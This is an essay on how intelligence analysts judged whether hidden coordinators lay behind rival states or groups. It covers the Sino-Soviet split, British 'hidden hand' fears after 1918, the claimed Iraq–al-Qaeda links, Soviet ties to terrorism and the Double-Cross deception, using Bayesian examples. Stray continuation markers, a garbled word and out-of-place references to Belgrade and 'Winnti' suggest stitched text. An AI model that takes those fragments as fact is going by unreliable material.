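Mao Zedong's communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949. In February 1950 they signed a 30-year treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union, and in June communist North Korea invaded South Korea. China sent an army to help the North that autumn, and Soviet pilots flew fighters on the same side. Moscow also gave Beijing 430 million dollars in credits under agreements of 1950 and 1954, according to NATO's *Sino-Soviet Economic Relations* (1958), a note by the French delegation. The real total was higher, because China also ran a large trade deficit that it could cover only by borrowing. In *The CIA and Double Demonology*, the former CIA officer Harold Ford describes how he and some colleagues came to reject the view that the communist states were a single bloc, but he grants that a lot of evidence supported it in the early 1950s.

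Most of that evidence showed an alliance or sponsorship, not control. China had its own reason to fight in Korea, since American-led troops were approaching its border, so it might have intervened whether it was an independent ally or a subordinate. While China and the Soviet Union wanted the same thing, nobody could tell which would give way in a disagreement, as with Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb army in 1992.

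The best evidence for a looser relationship came from Yugoslavia. Josip Broz Tito's communist partisans had won power mostly through their own fighting, and Tito resisted Soviet control of his army and economy. In 1948 Stalin withdrew his advisers, and the Cominform, a Moscow-dominated organisation of European communist parties, expelled the Yugoslavs. Tito arrested Stalin's supporters, began trading with the West and stayed in power.

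The Tito–Stalin break proved that two communist governments could become enemies. Its implications for China depended on which governments an observer compared China with. In most of Eastern Europe, communists had come to power behind the Soviet army, and none of those governments had left the bloc. The only European exceptions were Yugoslavia and Albania, and Yugoslavia had broken with Stalin. China's communists, like those in the two exceptions, had not come to power behind the Soviet army. Two cases are too few to give a probability, but they were a good reason not to dismiss a Chinese break as impossible. Mao's party condemned Tito in public, but if it feared Stalin's suspicion, it had good reason to do so whether or not it meant to stay loyal.

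American officials had considered such possibilities. Song (2018) finds in an undergraduate thesis, *American Perceptions of Sino-Soviet Relations*, that their views were fairly open and varied before 1950. In January 1950, while Mao was in Moscow for the treaty talks, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said publicly that the Soviet Union was trying to annex parts of China. Three days before the signing, he cabled reports that Soviet demands had angered Mao, and a rumour that Chinese premier Zhou Enlai had threatened to resign rather than accept them.

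Song attributes the later rigidity to four developments: the communist victory in China, the rise of McCarthyism (the hunt for supposed communists in American public life), a more militarised American strategy, and China's entry into the Korean War. The communist victory and China's entry into the war were new evidence about China. McCarthyism made it riskier to express doubts about the single bloc without adding any such evidence. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* adds that purges removed officials who might have argued for a subtler view. By 1953 the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy Towards Communist China* treated communist rule in China as a sudden southward advance of Russian influence.

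### The estimates and the analysts ahead of them

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a written judgement agreed among the American intelligence agencies. Suettinger explains in *Selected China NIEs, 1948-1976* that a small CIA office took about six to eight weeks to prepare one. The heads of the agencies then approved it or recorded their objections.

The agencies' first estimate of the relationship, in September 1952, was more careful than the public debate. The agencies concluded that China, unlike the Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe, was not "directly and completely controlled by the Kremlin". The State Department's *Relations Between the Chinese Communist Regime and the USSR* reproduces their reasoning. China's forces depended on Moscow for nearly all their heavy weapons, and a joint headquarters appeared to run the war in Korea. But the agencies did not think the Soviet advisers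 in China gave direct orders. Mao's party had also kept the same leaders for years, while Moscow had apparently dictated frequent and violent leadership changes in most other communist parties.

The agencies then listed what might divide the two governments. Moscow and Beijing had old border disputes and might compete to lead revolutions in Asia. China might want faster results there than Moscow did, or resent the terms of Soviet aid. The agencies thought a serious clash was certain if Moscow sought complete domination and China's future leaders refused it. But they expected shared aims to outweigh these differences for the two years the estimate covered, and they were right.

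Other CIA officers were meanwhile comparing what the two governments published and broadcast. In April 1952 they pointed to differences over Soviet aid to China's war effort and over China's rank in the communist world. In 1953 Philip Bridgham, Arthur Cohen and Leonard Jaffe examined Chinese claims from June 1951 that Mao had made a new contribution to Marxist theory and that his methods would suit revolutions in other colonial countries. The Soviet response had been remarkably cool. The three analysts predicted that if relations got worse for any reason, the first sign would probably be a disagreement about theory. In November 1954 a study used the word "conflict" for the first time, to describe differences over how fast China should industrialise and how far Moscow should support it against the West.

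These differences were better evidence that the Soviets did not control China than that the two countries would split. If Moscow had controlled Chinese propaganda, it would hardly have let China promote Mao as a rival authority. But two independent allies could argue about theory for decades without separating.

In September 1956 the CIA created a Sino-Soviet Studies Group, at first with only three or four senior specialists. According to the CIA's history of the group, its studies did not need approval from other offices or agencies, so none of them could make the group soften a conclusion. Ford says the group was created after the Chinese criticized how Moscow had crushed uprisings in Poland and Hungary, but the Hungarian uprising began only in October. The Chinese also seem to have made the opposite complaint about Hungary. The CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Rift* (1961) reports that they accused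 Moscow of having planned to withdraw its troops in the middle of the crisis, and said they had protested.

The group's best early material concerned China's communes, huge collective farms that Mao introduced in 1958 together with the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise in a few years. Chinese leaders presented the communes as an event of world importance, but senior Soviet officials at first didn't mention them. This silence was more informative than a difference in wording, because the Soviets would normally have given a loyal ally's greatest achievement at least polite praise. The group called its studies of the quarrel the Esau papers, after the biblical elder brother who lost his birthright to the younger.

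The formal estimates moved more slowly, as Ford's summary of them shows:

| Date | Estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1956 | NIE 13-56 | No significant weakening of ties through at least 1960 |
| March 1957 | NIE 13-57 | Conflicts of interest probable, but very unlikely to impair solidarity |
| July 1959 | NIE 13-59 | Interests increasingly hard to reconcile, but no feasible alternative to the alliance |
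| August 1960 | NIE 100-3-60 | The relationship is "not a monolith", but cohesive forces will stay stronger for five years |
| December 1960 | NIE 13-60 | Genuine resolution of the fundamental differences unlikely |
| February 1962 | NIE 11-5-62 | At best an even chance of avoiding a split that year |
| May 1963 | NIE 13-63 | National and party interests incompatible |

Ford wrote the first draft of NIE 100-3-60 and reports that members of the board above him insisted on weakening it. When a group must agree on one text, anyone with a veto can remove the sharpest sentence, and the result may be closer to the conventional view than an average of the participants' independent judgements would be.

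### What changed in 1960

In July 1960 Moscow suddenly ordered its experts in China to leave within the month. Analysts learned that Soviet and Chinese delegates had also been attacking each other at international communist meetings. Most important, in Ford's view, American and friendly intelligence services obtained copies of many letters the two parties had circulated about each other. In one denunciation, Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called the Chinese madmen who wanted war.

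Ford says the confrontations culminated in the 22nd Congress of the Soviet Communist Party in November 1960, but the meeting that month was a conference of 81 communist parties in Moscow. The 22nd Congress took place in October 1961. The CIA's *The New Stage of the Sino-Soviet Dispute* (1962) treats the congress as the end of an uneasy truce reached at the Moscow conference.

The private letters mattered because the two parties named each other in them, while earlier evidence had needed interpretation. In April 1960, for example, a Chinese journal published "Long Live Leninism", which criticised only Tito by name. Some analysts read the article as an attack on Moscow, but many observers doubted this. The Chinese official Bo Yibo confirmed decades later that the Soviet Union had been the target.

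By the CIA's account, the Chinese also said at the Moscow conference that the Soviets had demanded a joint Pacific fleet under Soviet command, sought naval bases in China and insisted on radar stations there that Soviet officers would command. The Chinese refused to let the parties decide matters by majority vote, because Moscow could usually assemble a majority. The Soviets replied that the Chinese were nationalists who wanted to be the sole interpreters of Marxism. The CIA's analysts couldn't verify every charge, but they thought Moscow's use of similar methods against Tito in Yugoslavia made the Chinese charges more credible.

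NIE 100-3-60 appeared on 9 August, after the experts had been ordered to leave, but their departure did not change the formal estimate. Eight days later, CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations*, a briefing for the National Security Council, compared a possible break to that of 1948 but said both governments would probably patch up their differences because a split would do them so much harm. By December the analysts had far more documents and the results of the Moscow conference, but in NIE 13-60 they still expected the alliance against the West to hold, according to ChinaTalk.

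Anyone relying on public statements could still have seen a united movement. CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Dispute* (1961) examines the joint declaration from the Moscow conference, which is dated 6 December 1960, the same day as NIE 13-60. Both governments had accepted an ambiguous text, and each then promoted its own interpretation.

The quarrel also tested Moscow's control over other communist states. Moscow put pressure on Albania for siding with China, and at the 22nd Congress Khrushchev publicly called for the overthrow of Albania's leaders. Zhou Enlai, who led the Chinese delegation, objected to the public attack, laid a wreath to Stalin and left early. Moscow broke off diplomatic relations with Albania in December 1961, but the Albanian leaders still didn't submit. China hadn't given way either, despite losing its Soviet experts and much of its Soviet trade. By the standard used for Belgrade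 in 1994, the Soviet Union had tried to make two supposed subordinates stop and failed with both.

### Who saw the break and who resisted

Ford thinks that knowledge of Chinese and Russian history did most to convince the analysts who saw the break coming. They knew that tsarist Russia had acquired more than 500,000 square miles that China claimed. They also knew that Moscow had pushed Mao's party into disastrous uprisings in China's cities during the 1920s and early 1930s, and that Stalin had given far more military help to the party's enemy, the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, than to the party. In Bayesian terms, these analysts had a higher prior for a quarrel, so the same ambiguous broadcasts could raise its probability enough for them to take it seriously.

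Specialists in communist theory reasoned from the doctrine the two governments shared. At a CIA meeting in 1960 that Ford attended, a group of them told doubters who explained the quarrel by national interests that they had "19th-century minds." Marxist theory distinguishes antagonistic contradictions, such as those between classes, from non-antagonistic ones, which people on the same side can settle peacefully. The theorists put the Sino-Soviet quarrel in the second category. It was then hard for any evidence to change their minds, because they could accept each new insult as real and still deny that it might lead to a rupture.

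Theory had some use, though, because the earliest signs of trouble were arguments about doctrine. The Sino-Soviet Studies Group included people who could interpret these arguments, such as Donald Zagoria, an expert on the official language of Soviet politics. The better analysts combined knowledge of theory and history. Ford was on the side that turned out to be right, and he doesn't look for cases in which a sense of history led analysts to expect breaks that never came. Someone who used the same history in 1952 to forecast a split within two years would have been wrong.

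Before 1960, senior officials reasonably objected that the case for a split rested on interpretation, while the alliance was visible. Some continued to doubt the split long after better evidence arrived. In June 1960 President Eisenhower told Chiang that none of the world leaders he had recently spoken to expected a split. Those leaders may all have been judging by the same public displays of unity, in which case their agreement added little evidence. A year later the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski was still calling talk of a prolonged or worsening split naive.

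The clearest case of resistance to the evidence of a split is the CIA's own director, John McCone. On 18 July 1963, CIA analysts wrote in *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US* that relations would almost certainly remain seriously ruptured for the foreseeable future. Thirteen days later, McCone told the National Security Council that the differences were very great but not very deep, and that he did not expect a final break. Jervis's ninth hypothesis, that governments see others as more centralised than they are, may explain part of this resistance. Ford also mentions more ordinary reasons. Experienced officials did not like to abandon established positions when middle-ranking analysts told them to, and one analyst who refused to recant received a poor performance report.

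### The claim that the quarrel was staged

In December 1959 Vice President Nixon asked whether Khrushchev might be trying to create the appearance of a quarrel with China. The question was sensible, since governments do sometimes stage such things. Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, had assured the National Security Council that the intelligence agencies unanimously thought the strains were genuine.

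Anatoly Golitsyn, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in December 1961, claimed that Moscow and Beijing were faking the split to deceive the West. Such a deception might persuade Western governments to relax, or to help one communist power against the other. Golitsyn convinced James Angleton, the head of CIA counterintelligence, but Ford reports that this remained a minority view, held for some years after 1963 by a few officers, most of them on Angleton's staff. Golitsyn set out his theory in a book, *New Lies for Old* (1984), in which he also described Albania's break with Moscow as staged.

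Taken as a theory of a hidden coordinator, this one can seem to explain everything. If Moscow and Beijing agree, they are one bloc, and if they quarrel, they are one bloc pretending. But the probabilities of agreement and quarrel under any theory must add up to one. The following invented figures show what this means for the evidence:

| | Probability of public harmony | Probability of public quarrel |
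|---|---|---|
| Two independent states | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One bloc that seldom stages quarrels | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| One bloc that often stages quarrels | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a single bloc seldom stages quarrels, harmony favors that hypothesis over two independent states by a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and a quarrel counts against it by a factor of about 2.7. If the bloc often stages quarrels, a quarrel doesn't count against the hypothesis, but harmony no longer supports it. Someone who claims that the theory predicted the insults of 1960 therefore can't also count the friendly years of the early 1950s as evidence for a single bloc. A version in which the bloc shows harmony first and stages a quarrel later could predict both periods, but its proponent would have to specify that sequence in advance or give it a low prior, because many other sequences were possible.

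Some kinds of evidence still distinguish a real quarrel from a staged one. The captured letters are weaker evidence against a staged quarrel than against the idea that no quarrel existed, because a deceiver would want Western spies to find angry letters. The propaganda films that both countries later made about their border fighting are also weak evidence, for the same reason, although Ford found them convincing.

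Acts that seriously harmed the supposed deceivers are harder to explain as deception. According to the CIA's 1963 memorandum, the loss of Soviet deliveries and technical help had done enormous damage to China's economy and armed forces. The Soviet Union had lost Albania and its unchallenged leadership of the world communist movement. A deceiver may sacrifice something to be believed, as British intelligence did when it gave the Germans true information through agents it controlled. But the expected gain has to outweigh the sacrifice, and for Golitsyn's theory to hold, it had to be large enough to justify a decade of such losses.

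From March to May 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought nine series of clashes along the frontier, from Manchuria to Central Asia. Song puts the casualties in the hundreds on each side. That August, the intelligence agencies wrote in the State Department's *The USSR and China* (1969) that it had become reasonable for the first time to ask whether a major war between the two might break out soon. By then the two governments were massing troops against each other on the frontier, where the soldiers couldn't threaten anybody in the West. If the split was meant to deceive the United States, it went badly for Moscow, because President Nixon used it to improve relations with China.

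Records that became public much later also support the conclusion that the split was real. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that the Russians had never had faith in the Chinese people, and that Stalin had been among the worst. Two partners in a deception would have had little reason to keep up the pretense with each other in private. Anyone who claims that the records were forged is adding another deception to explain new evidence, and each such addition makes the theory of a staged split less probable.

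The lack of a confession, by contrast, is only weak evidence that the quarrel was real. If it was staged, only a few leaders on each side may have needed to know, since soldiers can fight a real battle without knowing why their governments ordered it.

### Vietnam and the effect on policy

Better intelligence did have some effect in Washington. In 1961 the State Department formed its own group to study the quarrel. An official who took notes at a department planning meeting in January 1962 recalled it as a turning point, the first time those present had seriously considered a permanent split and how the United States might use it. By 1963 some officials were hinting in speeches at less hostility towards China.

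Little came of these beginnings, largely because of Vietnam, according to Ford. President Johnson took office in November 1963, and the war soon dominated his foreign policy. Moscow and Beijing both supported the Vietnamese communists, which many officials took as evidence that the two were cooperating. The belief in a single bloc also supported the main argument for the war, that a communist victory in Vietnam would bring down the rest of Southeast Asia.

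Yet the Soviet Union and China were just as likely to aid North Vietnam if they were rivals. As Song describes it, they competed for North Vietnam's favour, and neither could easily cut its support without losing influence there to the other. A single coordinator in Moscow could have offered to restrain North Vietnam in return for American concessions elsewhere. Two competing sponsors were less able to make or keep such a bargain. Neither sponsor ran North Vietnam. *North Vietnam and Sino-Soviet Relations*, a CIA study, found that the country's communists had never been a satellite of the Soviet Union or of China.

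Treating the communist states as a single bloc was at most one cause of the Vietnam War. American leaders also worried about their credibility with allies and about being blamed at home for losing another country to communism. Someone who fully accepted that the bloc had split could still think a communist Vietnam would harm the United States. In a July 1963 memorandum, the CIA warned that immediately after a complete break, both communist powers would still be hostile to the United States and almost as strong as before. But officials who assumed a single bloc had less reason to ask whether China's historical rivalry with Vietnam, or its fear of the Soviet Union, might limit the consequences of a communist victory.

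Domestic politics also slowed the change in policy. Ford points out that the Democrats, whom Republicans accused of having "lost" China, could not approach Beijing as easily as Nixon could. A president may believe that two enemies are separate but find it too politically risky to act on that belief.

### Pressure as a wedge

Some historians reply that officials understood more than this account suggests. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *The Long Peace* (1987) that the Truman and Eisenhower administrations knew of the tensions between Moscow and Beijing and tried to exploit them. Tito's break with Moscow had shown the benefits of a split, and Truman's government helped Yugoslavia survive outside the bloc. With China, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred pressure to friendliness. In December 1953 he told the British and French leaders that an isolated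 China would have to ask Moscow for more help than it could give, and that the strain might separate them. Historians call this a "wedge" strategy.

Marc Selverstone's *Constructing the Monolith* (2009), on American and British thinking between 1945 and 1950, also suggests that ignorance was only part of the explanation. Officials could know that communist parties had differences and still describe them as a single conspiracy, because doing so made a confusing world easier to explain and helped win support for their policies. If so, a speech about one communist bloc is poor evidence of what the speaker believed. Eisenhower's remark to Chiang, for example, may have been partly politeness to an ally.

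Officials could have supported the policy of pressure whether they believed in one enemy or hoped to divide two. Their private documents are therefore better evidence of what they thought, but the documents conflict. Dulles's argument in 1953 makes sense only if he thought that China and the Soviet Union could separate. But Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Far East, described Mao in a 1958 memorandum to a colleague as slavishly following Moscow's line. Nixon's questions in 1959 and 1960 suggest that he wasn't sure the quarrel was real.

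In their 1963 memorandum, the CIA's analysts thought American pressure had hastened the split and perhaps deepened it, although Soviet and Chinese actions were the main cause. They argued that American strength had denied Mao Taiwan and made Khrushchev reluctant to risk a nuclear war for Chinese aims. Their account is plausible, since the two governments did argue about how much risk to take against the United States. But the analysts were crediting their own government's policy after the event, and they could not compare the outcome with what would have happened if Washington had treated China more gently.

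Others expected pressure to bring China and the Soviet Union closer together. The agencies' 1952 estimate listed fear of American action among the things that united them. In May 1962 the diplomat George Kennan warned that continued military confrontation would leave them little choice but to suppress their differences. Pressure may well have both united and divided them, by making China more dependent on Soviet help and more resentful when Moscow refused it. Anyone who supports using pressure to split them, and expects unity at first and division later, has to say roughly when the change should come. Otherwise the strategy would seem to be working whether the two governments united or split.

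## Coordinators wrongly assumed and coordinators missed

Thirty years before American officials took Moscow and Beijing for one bloc, British officials wrongly assumed that a single coordinator was behind unrest in the Middle East and India. Later records let us check that judgement and four others. In two of the four, Americans suspected that a foreign government was behind terrorists. In the other two, both from the Second World War, an intelligence service didn't notice that the enemy controlled its agents.

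### The hidden hand, 1918–24

Egyptians revolted in March 1919, after Britain deported the nationalist leader Saad Zaghlul. In April, troops under a British officer killed hundreds of people at a gathering in Amritsar, in northern India. In May the new ruler of Afghanistan attacked British India, and Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general, began to organise Turkish resistance to the Allied occupation. In the summer of 1920 much of Iraq rebelled against the British.

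Many British officials saw one conspiracy behind all this. *The British Empire vs. The Hidden Hand* (2010), by the historian John Ferris, studies their thinking, and its subtitle refers to a "CUP-Jew-German-Bolshevik combination". The CUP was the Committee of Union and Progress, the party of the Young Turks, who had ruled the Ottoman Empire during the war. Norman Bray, an intelligence officer attached to the India Office, attributed the Iraqi revolt to inspiration from Berlin and Moscow.

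Some of this theory was based on fact. During the war Germany had tried to stir up revolution among its enemies' subjects. It sponsored a jihad in the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia, according to a review in The Independent of the historian Sean McMeekin's work. John Buchan's thriller *Greenmantle* (1916) imagined such a plot and came close to the truth, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. After the war, exiled Young Turks dealt with the Bolsheviks, who in turn sent Kemal gold and weapons. The supposed Jewish role came from prejudice. Before 1914, staff at the British embassy in Constantinople had convinced themselves that Jews and Freemasons steered the Young Turks, so they already had a coordinator to blame when trouble came.

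Officials linked the Germans to the Young Turks, the Young Turks to the Bolsheviks, and the Bolsheviks to Kemal, and ended up with an organization that could supposedly raise a mob in Cairo. Several of these links were real, but nobody had shown that orders passed along the chain. Security companies later made the name "Winnti" meaningless in much the same way.

They neglected the possibility of a common cause. David Fromkin argued in *A Peace to End All Peace* (1989) that Britain was itself an outside power connected with every one of these outbreaks. British armies had requisitioned labour and animals, British officials had stayed on after the war, and the Allies were dividing up the Ottoman Empire, whose sultan many Indian Muslims regarded as their caliph. These grievances gave people enough reason to act without instructions from Berlin.

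The timing of the revolts was also evidence against a single director. Someone who could order them all would have wanted them in the same month, but they came one after another, and by the time Iraq revolted in 1920 Britain could send reinforcements from India.

Historians have since studied the supposed partners from the Turkish side. One doctoral thesis, *The Young Turk Aftermath*, draws partly on archives in Ankara. Kemal and the exiled Young Turks were rivals as often as allies. Enver Pasha, the wartime minister who had gone to Moscow for help, wanted to return to Anatolia, and Kemal kept him out. Enver then turned on the Bolsheviks and joined a rebellion in Central Asia, where the Red Army killed him in August 1922. At the Lausanne peace conference, Moscow wanted the straits into the Black Sea closed to foreign warships, but Kemal's government accepted terms that let them through, which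 it would hardly have done if Moscow had controlled him.

### Iraq and al-Qaeda

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had several reports that seemed to connect al-Qaeda with Saddam Hussein's government. Iraqi officials and al-Qaeda members had been in contact during the 1990s. A source of the Czech security service said that Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague on 9 April 2001. A captured al-Qaeda trainer, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, said Iraq had trained members of the group in chemical and biological weapons. In 2002 the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi spent some months in Baghdad.

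The Bush administration inferred a working partnership from this. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2006), President Bush defended Vice President Cheney's claim of "long-established ties" in June 2004 and called Zarqawi the best evidence of a connection.

Contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda were poor evidence of a partnership, because two enemies of the United States had reason to talk even if they never agreed on anything. The independent 9/11 Commission accepted in July 2004 that there had been contacts, but found no evidence that they had "ever developed into a collaborative operational relationship", or that Iraq had helped with any attack on the United States.

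A simpler check, of where Atta had been, counted against the Prague report. A bank camera photographed him in Virginia on 4 April, and his mobile phone was used in Florida on the 6th, 9th, 10th and 11th. Someone else could have used the phone, but investigators found no record that he had left the United States. Al-Libi withdrew his statement in January 2004. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had suspected as early as February 2002 that he was misleading his interrogators.

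The agencies had assumed, plausibly, that because Iraq was a police state, its intelligence service must have known Zarqawi was there and at least tolerated him. After the invasion, American investigators could read Iraqi files and question the officials who had written them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compares what they found with the earlier assessments. The committee concluded that Saddam had tried and failed to find and capture Zarqawi, as The Washington Times (2006) reported. Collinson's *No Qaeda-Saddam Links* (2006) quotes the finding that Saddam distrusted al-Qaeda, refused all its requests for support and saw Islamic extremists as a threat to his regime.

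Iraq's refusals of al-Qaeda's requests are much better evidence than the contacts between them about whether the two were partners. If they had been, al-Qaeda would sometimes have received what it asked for. Iraqi officials in American custody had a motive to deny any partnership, which weakens their statements, but they had no such motive when they wrote the captured documents.

The analysts were more cautious than the politicians. An earlier report by the same committee, in 2004, found that CIA analysts had reasonably concluded there was no "established, formal" relationship and no proof of joint attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq-Al Qaeda Link Discounted*. *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief* (Mazzetti, 2006) reports that the CIA went further in autumn 2005 and repudiated the claim about Zarqawi. Yet President Bush was still asserting a link the following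 summer.

Tony Snow, the White House spokesman, replied that members of both parties had reached the same conclusions from the same intelligence in 2002 and 2003 (Los Angeles Times' *Senate*). That defence is weaker than it sounds, because people who read the same intelligence are not independent witnesses. The committee later compared senior officials' speeches with the intelligence available to them (Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). In 2008 it concluded that the intelligence supported the officials' statements about Zarqawi's safe haven, but not their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. So the analysts had made one factual error about Zarqawi, while the politicians had presented contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda as an alliance.

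### Moscow and international terrorism

In the 1970s, left-wing and Palestinian groups hijacked aircraft, kidnapped businessmen and planted bombs across Western Europe. Many used Marxist language, trained in the same Middle Eastern camps and carried Soviet-bloc weapons. Claire Sterling, an American journalist, argued in *The Terror Network* (1981) that almost all of this terrorism could be traced to Moscow. Gasztold's *The People's Republic of Poland, the Soviet bloc and international terrorism* summarises her claim that the KGB and allied services backed the Red Army Faction in West Germany, the Red Brigades in Italy, Irish and Basque militants, and the Venezuelan known as Carlos, all to destabilise the West. William Casey, the new director of the CIA, reportedly told a sceptical officer that he had learned more from Sterling's book than from someone he paid $50,000 a year.

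That spring the American agencies were drafting a Special National Intelligence Estimate, an NIE written to answer an urgent question. On 29 April the director of the DIA, General Eugene Tighe, refused to endorse the draft. In his memorandum, which the CIA released under the title *SNIE on Soviet Support for Terrorism* (1981), he objected even to the word "support", because it implied that Moscow's allies acted independently. If Bulgaria sent arms to Turkish terrorists, he wrote, "the mastermind of the act resides in Moscow not Sofia". He expected gaps in the direct evidence, because the Soviets worked through intermediaries, and thought logic could easily fill them.

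Since a careful coordinator leaves few traces, the thin evidence neither refuted nor supported Tighe's view. He argued instead that Moscow must be in charge of these clients because they depended on it for arms and money. The International Court of Justice rejected the same inference five years later, when it ruled on the contras.

The agencies agreed on a text in May, and Garthoff reproduces its key judgements in *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*. The agencies distinguished between national insurgencies, separatist movements and small "nihilist" groups such as the Red Brigades. They judged that Moscow directly or indirectly supported many of the insurgencies and some of the separatist movements, and that it had helped to coordinate and deliver arms in El Salvador. Some of these groups accepted a measure of Soviet control, but many did not. Soviet allies sometimes gave the nihilи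 groups weapons and training, but Moscow did not coordinate their attacks. The DIA and the intelligence chiefs of the Army, Air Force and Marines dissented on that last point. The majority admitted that its evidence on the nihilists was thin and partly contradictory, even after years of close attention.

The dispute was easy to miss at a Senate hearing that year, where Sterling was among the witnesses. The chairman said later that the witnesses had agreed that the Soviet Union was responsible for supporting and encouraging terrorists (U.S. Senate). Most of the agencies had agreed on this too, but the dispute was over who chose the targets. In 1986 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, also reported considerable evidence that Moscow supported terrorists as a matter of policy (Reuters, *London Institute Cites Soviet Support for Terror*). Sterling's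 readers could easily take that as confirmation of her much larger claim.

In August 1986, a new estimate from the Director of Central Intelligence, *The Soviet Bloc Role in International Terrorism and Revolutionary Violence*, gave more attention to rival explanations. The agencies judged that much of the world's turmoil came from local disputes that had nothing to do with communism, and that many non-communist extremists had copied the methods of groups that Moscow supported. They also judged that Moscow avoided direct contact with the most notorious Middle Eastern groups, including the Abu Nidal Organization.

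The agencies had to correct the last judgement within seven months. Their update, the Director of Central Intelligence's *The Soviet Bloc Role in International Terrorism and Revolutionary Violence* (1987), reported signs of a continuing Soviet liaison with Abu Nidal. East Germany had reportedly agreed to train his men, and his front companies did business there and in Poland, where officials welcomed the hard currency. The agencies still didn't believe the host governments controlled what he did abroad.

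After 1989 historians could read many of the East European files. The relationships differed a great deal:

| Group | Help from the Soviet bloc | Evidence about who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wadie Haddad's faction of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine | KGB arms, money and training | It carried out some tasks for the KGB, but its leaders balked at a kidnapping |
| Carlos | Shelter in Budapest, Bucharest and East Berlin | Romania's secret police praised one bombing; he refused to move to Cuba |
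| Red Army Faction | East German shelter, and training for some members | No sign that Moscow directed its attacks |

Haddad's case shows that the KGB was closer to terrorists than many sceptics had supposed. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the Soviet leader Brezhnev that the KGB had been in secret working contact with Haddad since 1968 (Andropov (1974), in *Haddad (PFLP) contacts*). A year later Andropov (1975) reported a delivery of 53 submachine guns, 50 handguns (ten with silencers) and 34,000 rounds of ammunition. The weapons were all foreign-made, which would have helped to hide their source. Gasztold adds that the KGB wanted Haddad's men to kidnap a CIA officer in Beirut, but the plan failed mainly because the group's leaders thought it too risky. He also cites Ronen Bergman's claim that Haddad's men killed Soviet defectors for the KGB. If that is right, the KGB directed particular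 acts without controlling the group.

Carlos's hosts had even less control over him. His group bombed the Munich headquarters of Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station, in February 1981, and senior officers of the Romanian secret police congratulated him. But two months later Hungary was asking its allies how to get rid of him, according to RFE/RL, and he turned down a suggestion to move to Cuba. Hosts who couldn't make him leave are unlikely to have chosen all his targets.

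Scholars still disagree about how much East Germany and the Soviet Union supported the Red Army Faction. Howard, in *Bearer of Secrets*, writes that the Stasi, the East German secret police, resettled some members and trained others in 1980 and 1981. Wunschik (2011), in *La protección del terrorismo*, describes the Stasi protecting members and helping those who wanted to retire, but not providing weapons or material support. Lozo (2017), in *Terrorism myths*, concludes that Moscow never supported the group's attacks because it cared more about détente with the West.

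Gasztold finds no common bloc policy on terrorism. The communist states made their own arrangements with terrorists, though none that harmed Soviet interests, and their intelligence services usually hid these contacts from one another. Adrian Hänni, who edited a collection of studies on the subject, told The Guardian (*How cold war spymasters found arrogance of Carlos the Jackal too hot*, 2020) that the archives show governments on the defensive and contain no evidence of a plan to destabilise the West. This isn't proof, because Russia's intelligence files remain closed. But if Moscow had run a campaign through East Berlin and Budapest, the archives there should contain instructions for it. Historians have instead found evidence that the host governments were worried about the terrorists.

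The majority in 1981 therefore seems to have been right about central direction, and Tighe was right that there was more support than the agencies could prove. Gasztold writes that many of Sterling's revelations came from American, British, French and Israeli disinformation. Casey may therefore have been persuaded partly by his own government's disinformation.

### Double-Cross

During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, caught German spies and offered many of them the choice to work for Britain or face prison or execution. A committee chaired by the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman decided what true and false information the spies could send. By the summer of 1942, MI5 was fairly sure that it ran the whole German network in Britain.

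The Abwehr, German military intelligence, failed to see that the same deception planners supplied the material for two of its agents' reports. One agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard in London whom the British called Garbo. He claimed to have 27 sub-agents, but he and his British case officer had made them all up. The other was Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer who appeared to be well placed among the Allied staffs. The two men's reports fitted together, and the Abwehr took this as confirmation.

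In June 1944 this helped to protect the Normandy landings. On 9 June, three days after the landings began, Garbo reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Czerniawski had described a large, nonexistent army waiting in south-east England. After the war Roger Hesketh, one of the deception planners, compared the agents' messages with captured German intelligence summaries and found that the summaries included the false army. German divisions also stayed near Calais because the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic, and because German commanders had already expected an attack there.

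A numerical example shows the danger of counting agreement as confirmation. Suppose the Germans think Calais and Normandy are equally likely, and an honest agent names the right place with probability 0.8. If three independent agents all name Calais, the likelihood ratio is 0.8³ ÷ 0.2³, or 64, and the probability of Calais rises to 0.98.

The result changes if there is a probability of 0.1 that the enemy runs all three agents and has them name the wrong place. The probability that all three name Calais is then 0.9 × 0.512, or 0.461, if the real target is Calais, and 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1, or 0.107, if it is Normandy. The ratio drops to 4.3 and the probability of Calais to 0.81. With ten agents who all name Calais, the same calculation gives a probability of just under one half. Ten honest agents would rarely all be right, so perfect agreement mostly suggests that one person is writing the reports,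 and in this example it raises the probability of common control from 0.1 to about 0.5.

To avoid this trap, Masterman's committee gave different agents different fragments, some trivial or mistaken, and let German analysts assemble the picture themselves. Masterman also explains in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that Britain executed some captured spies partly to convince the Germans that the others were free.

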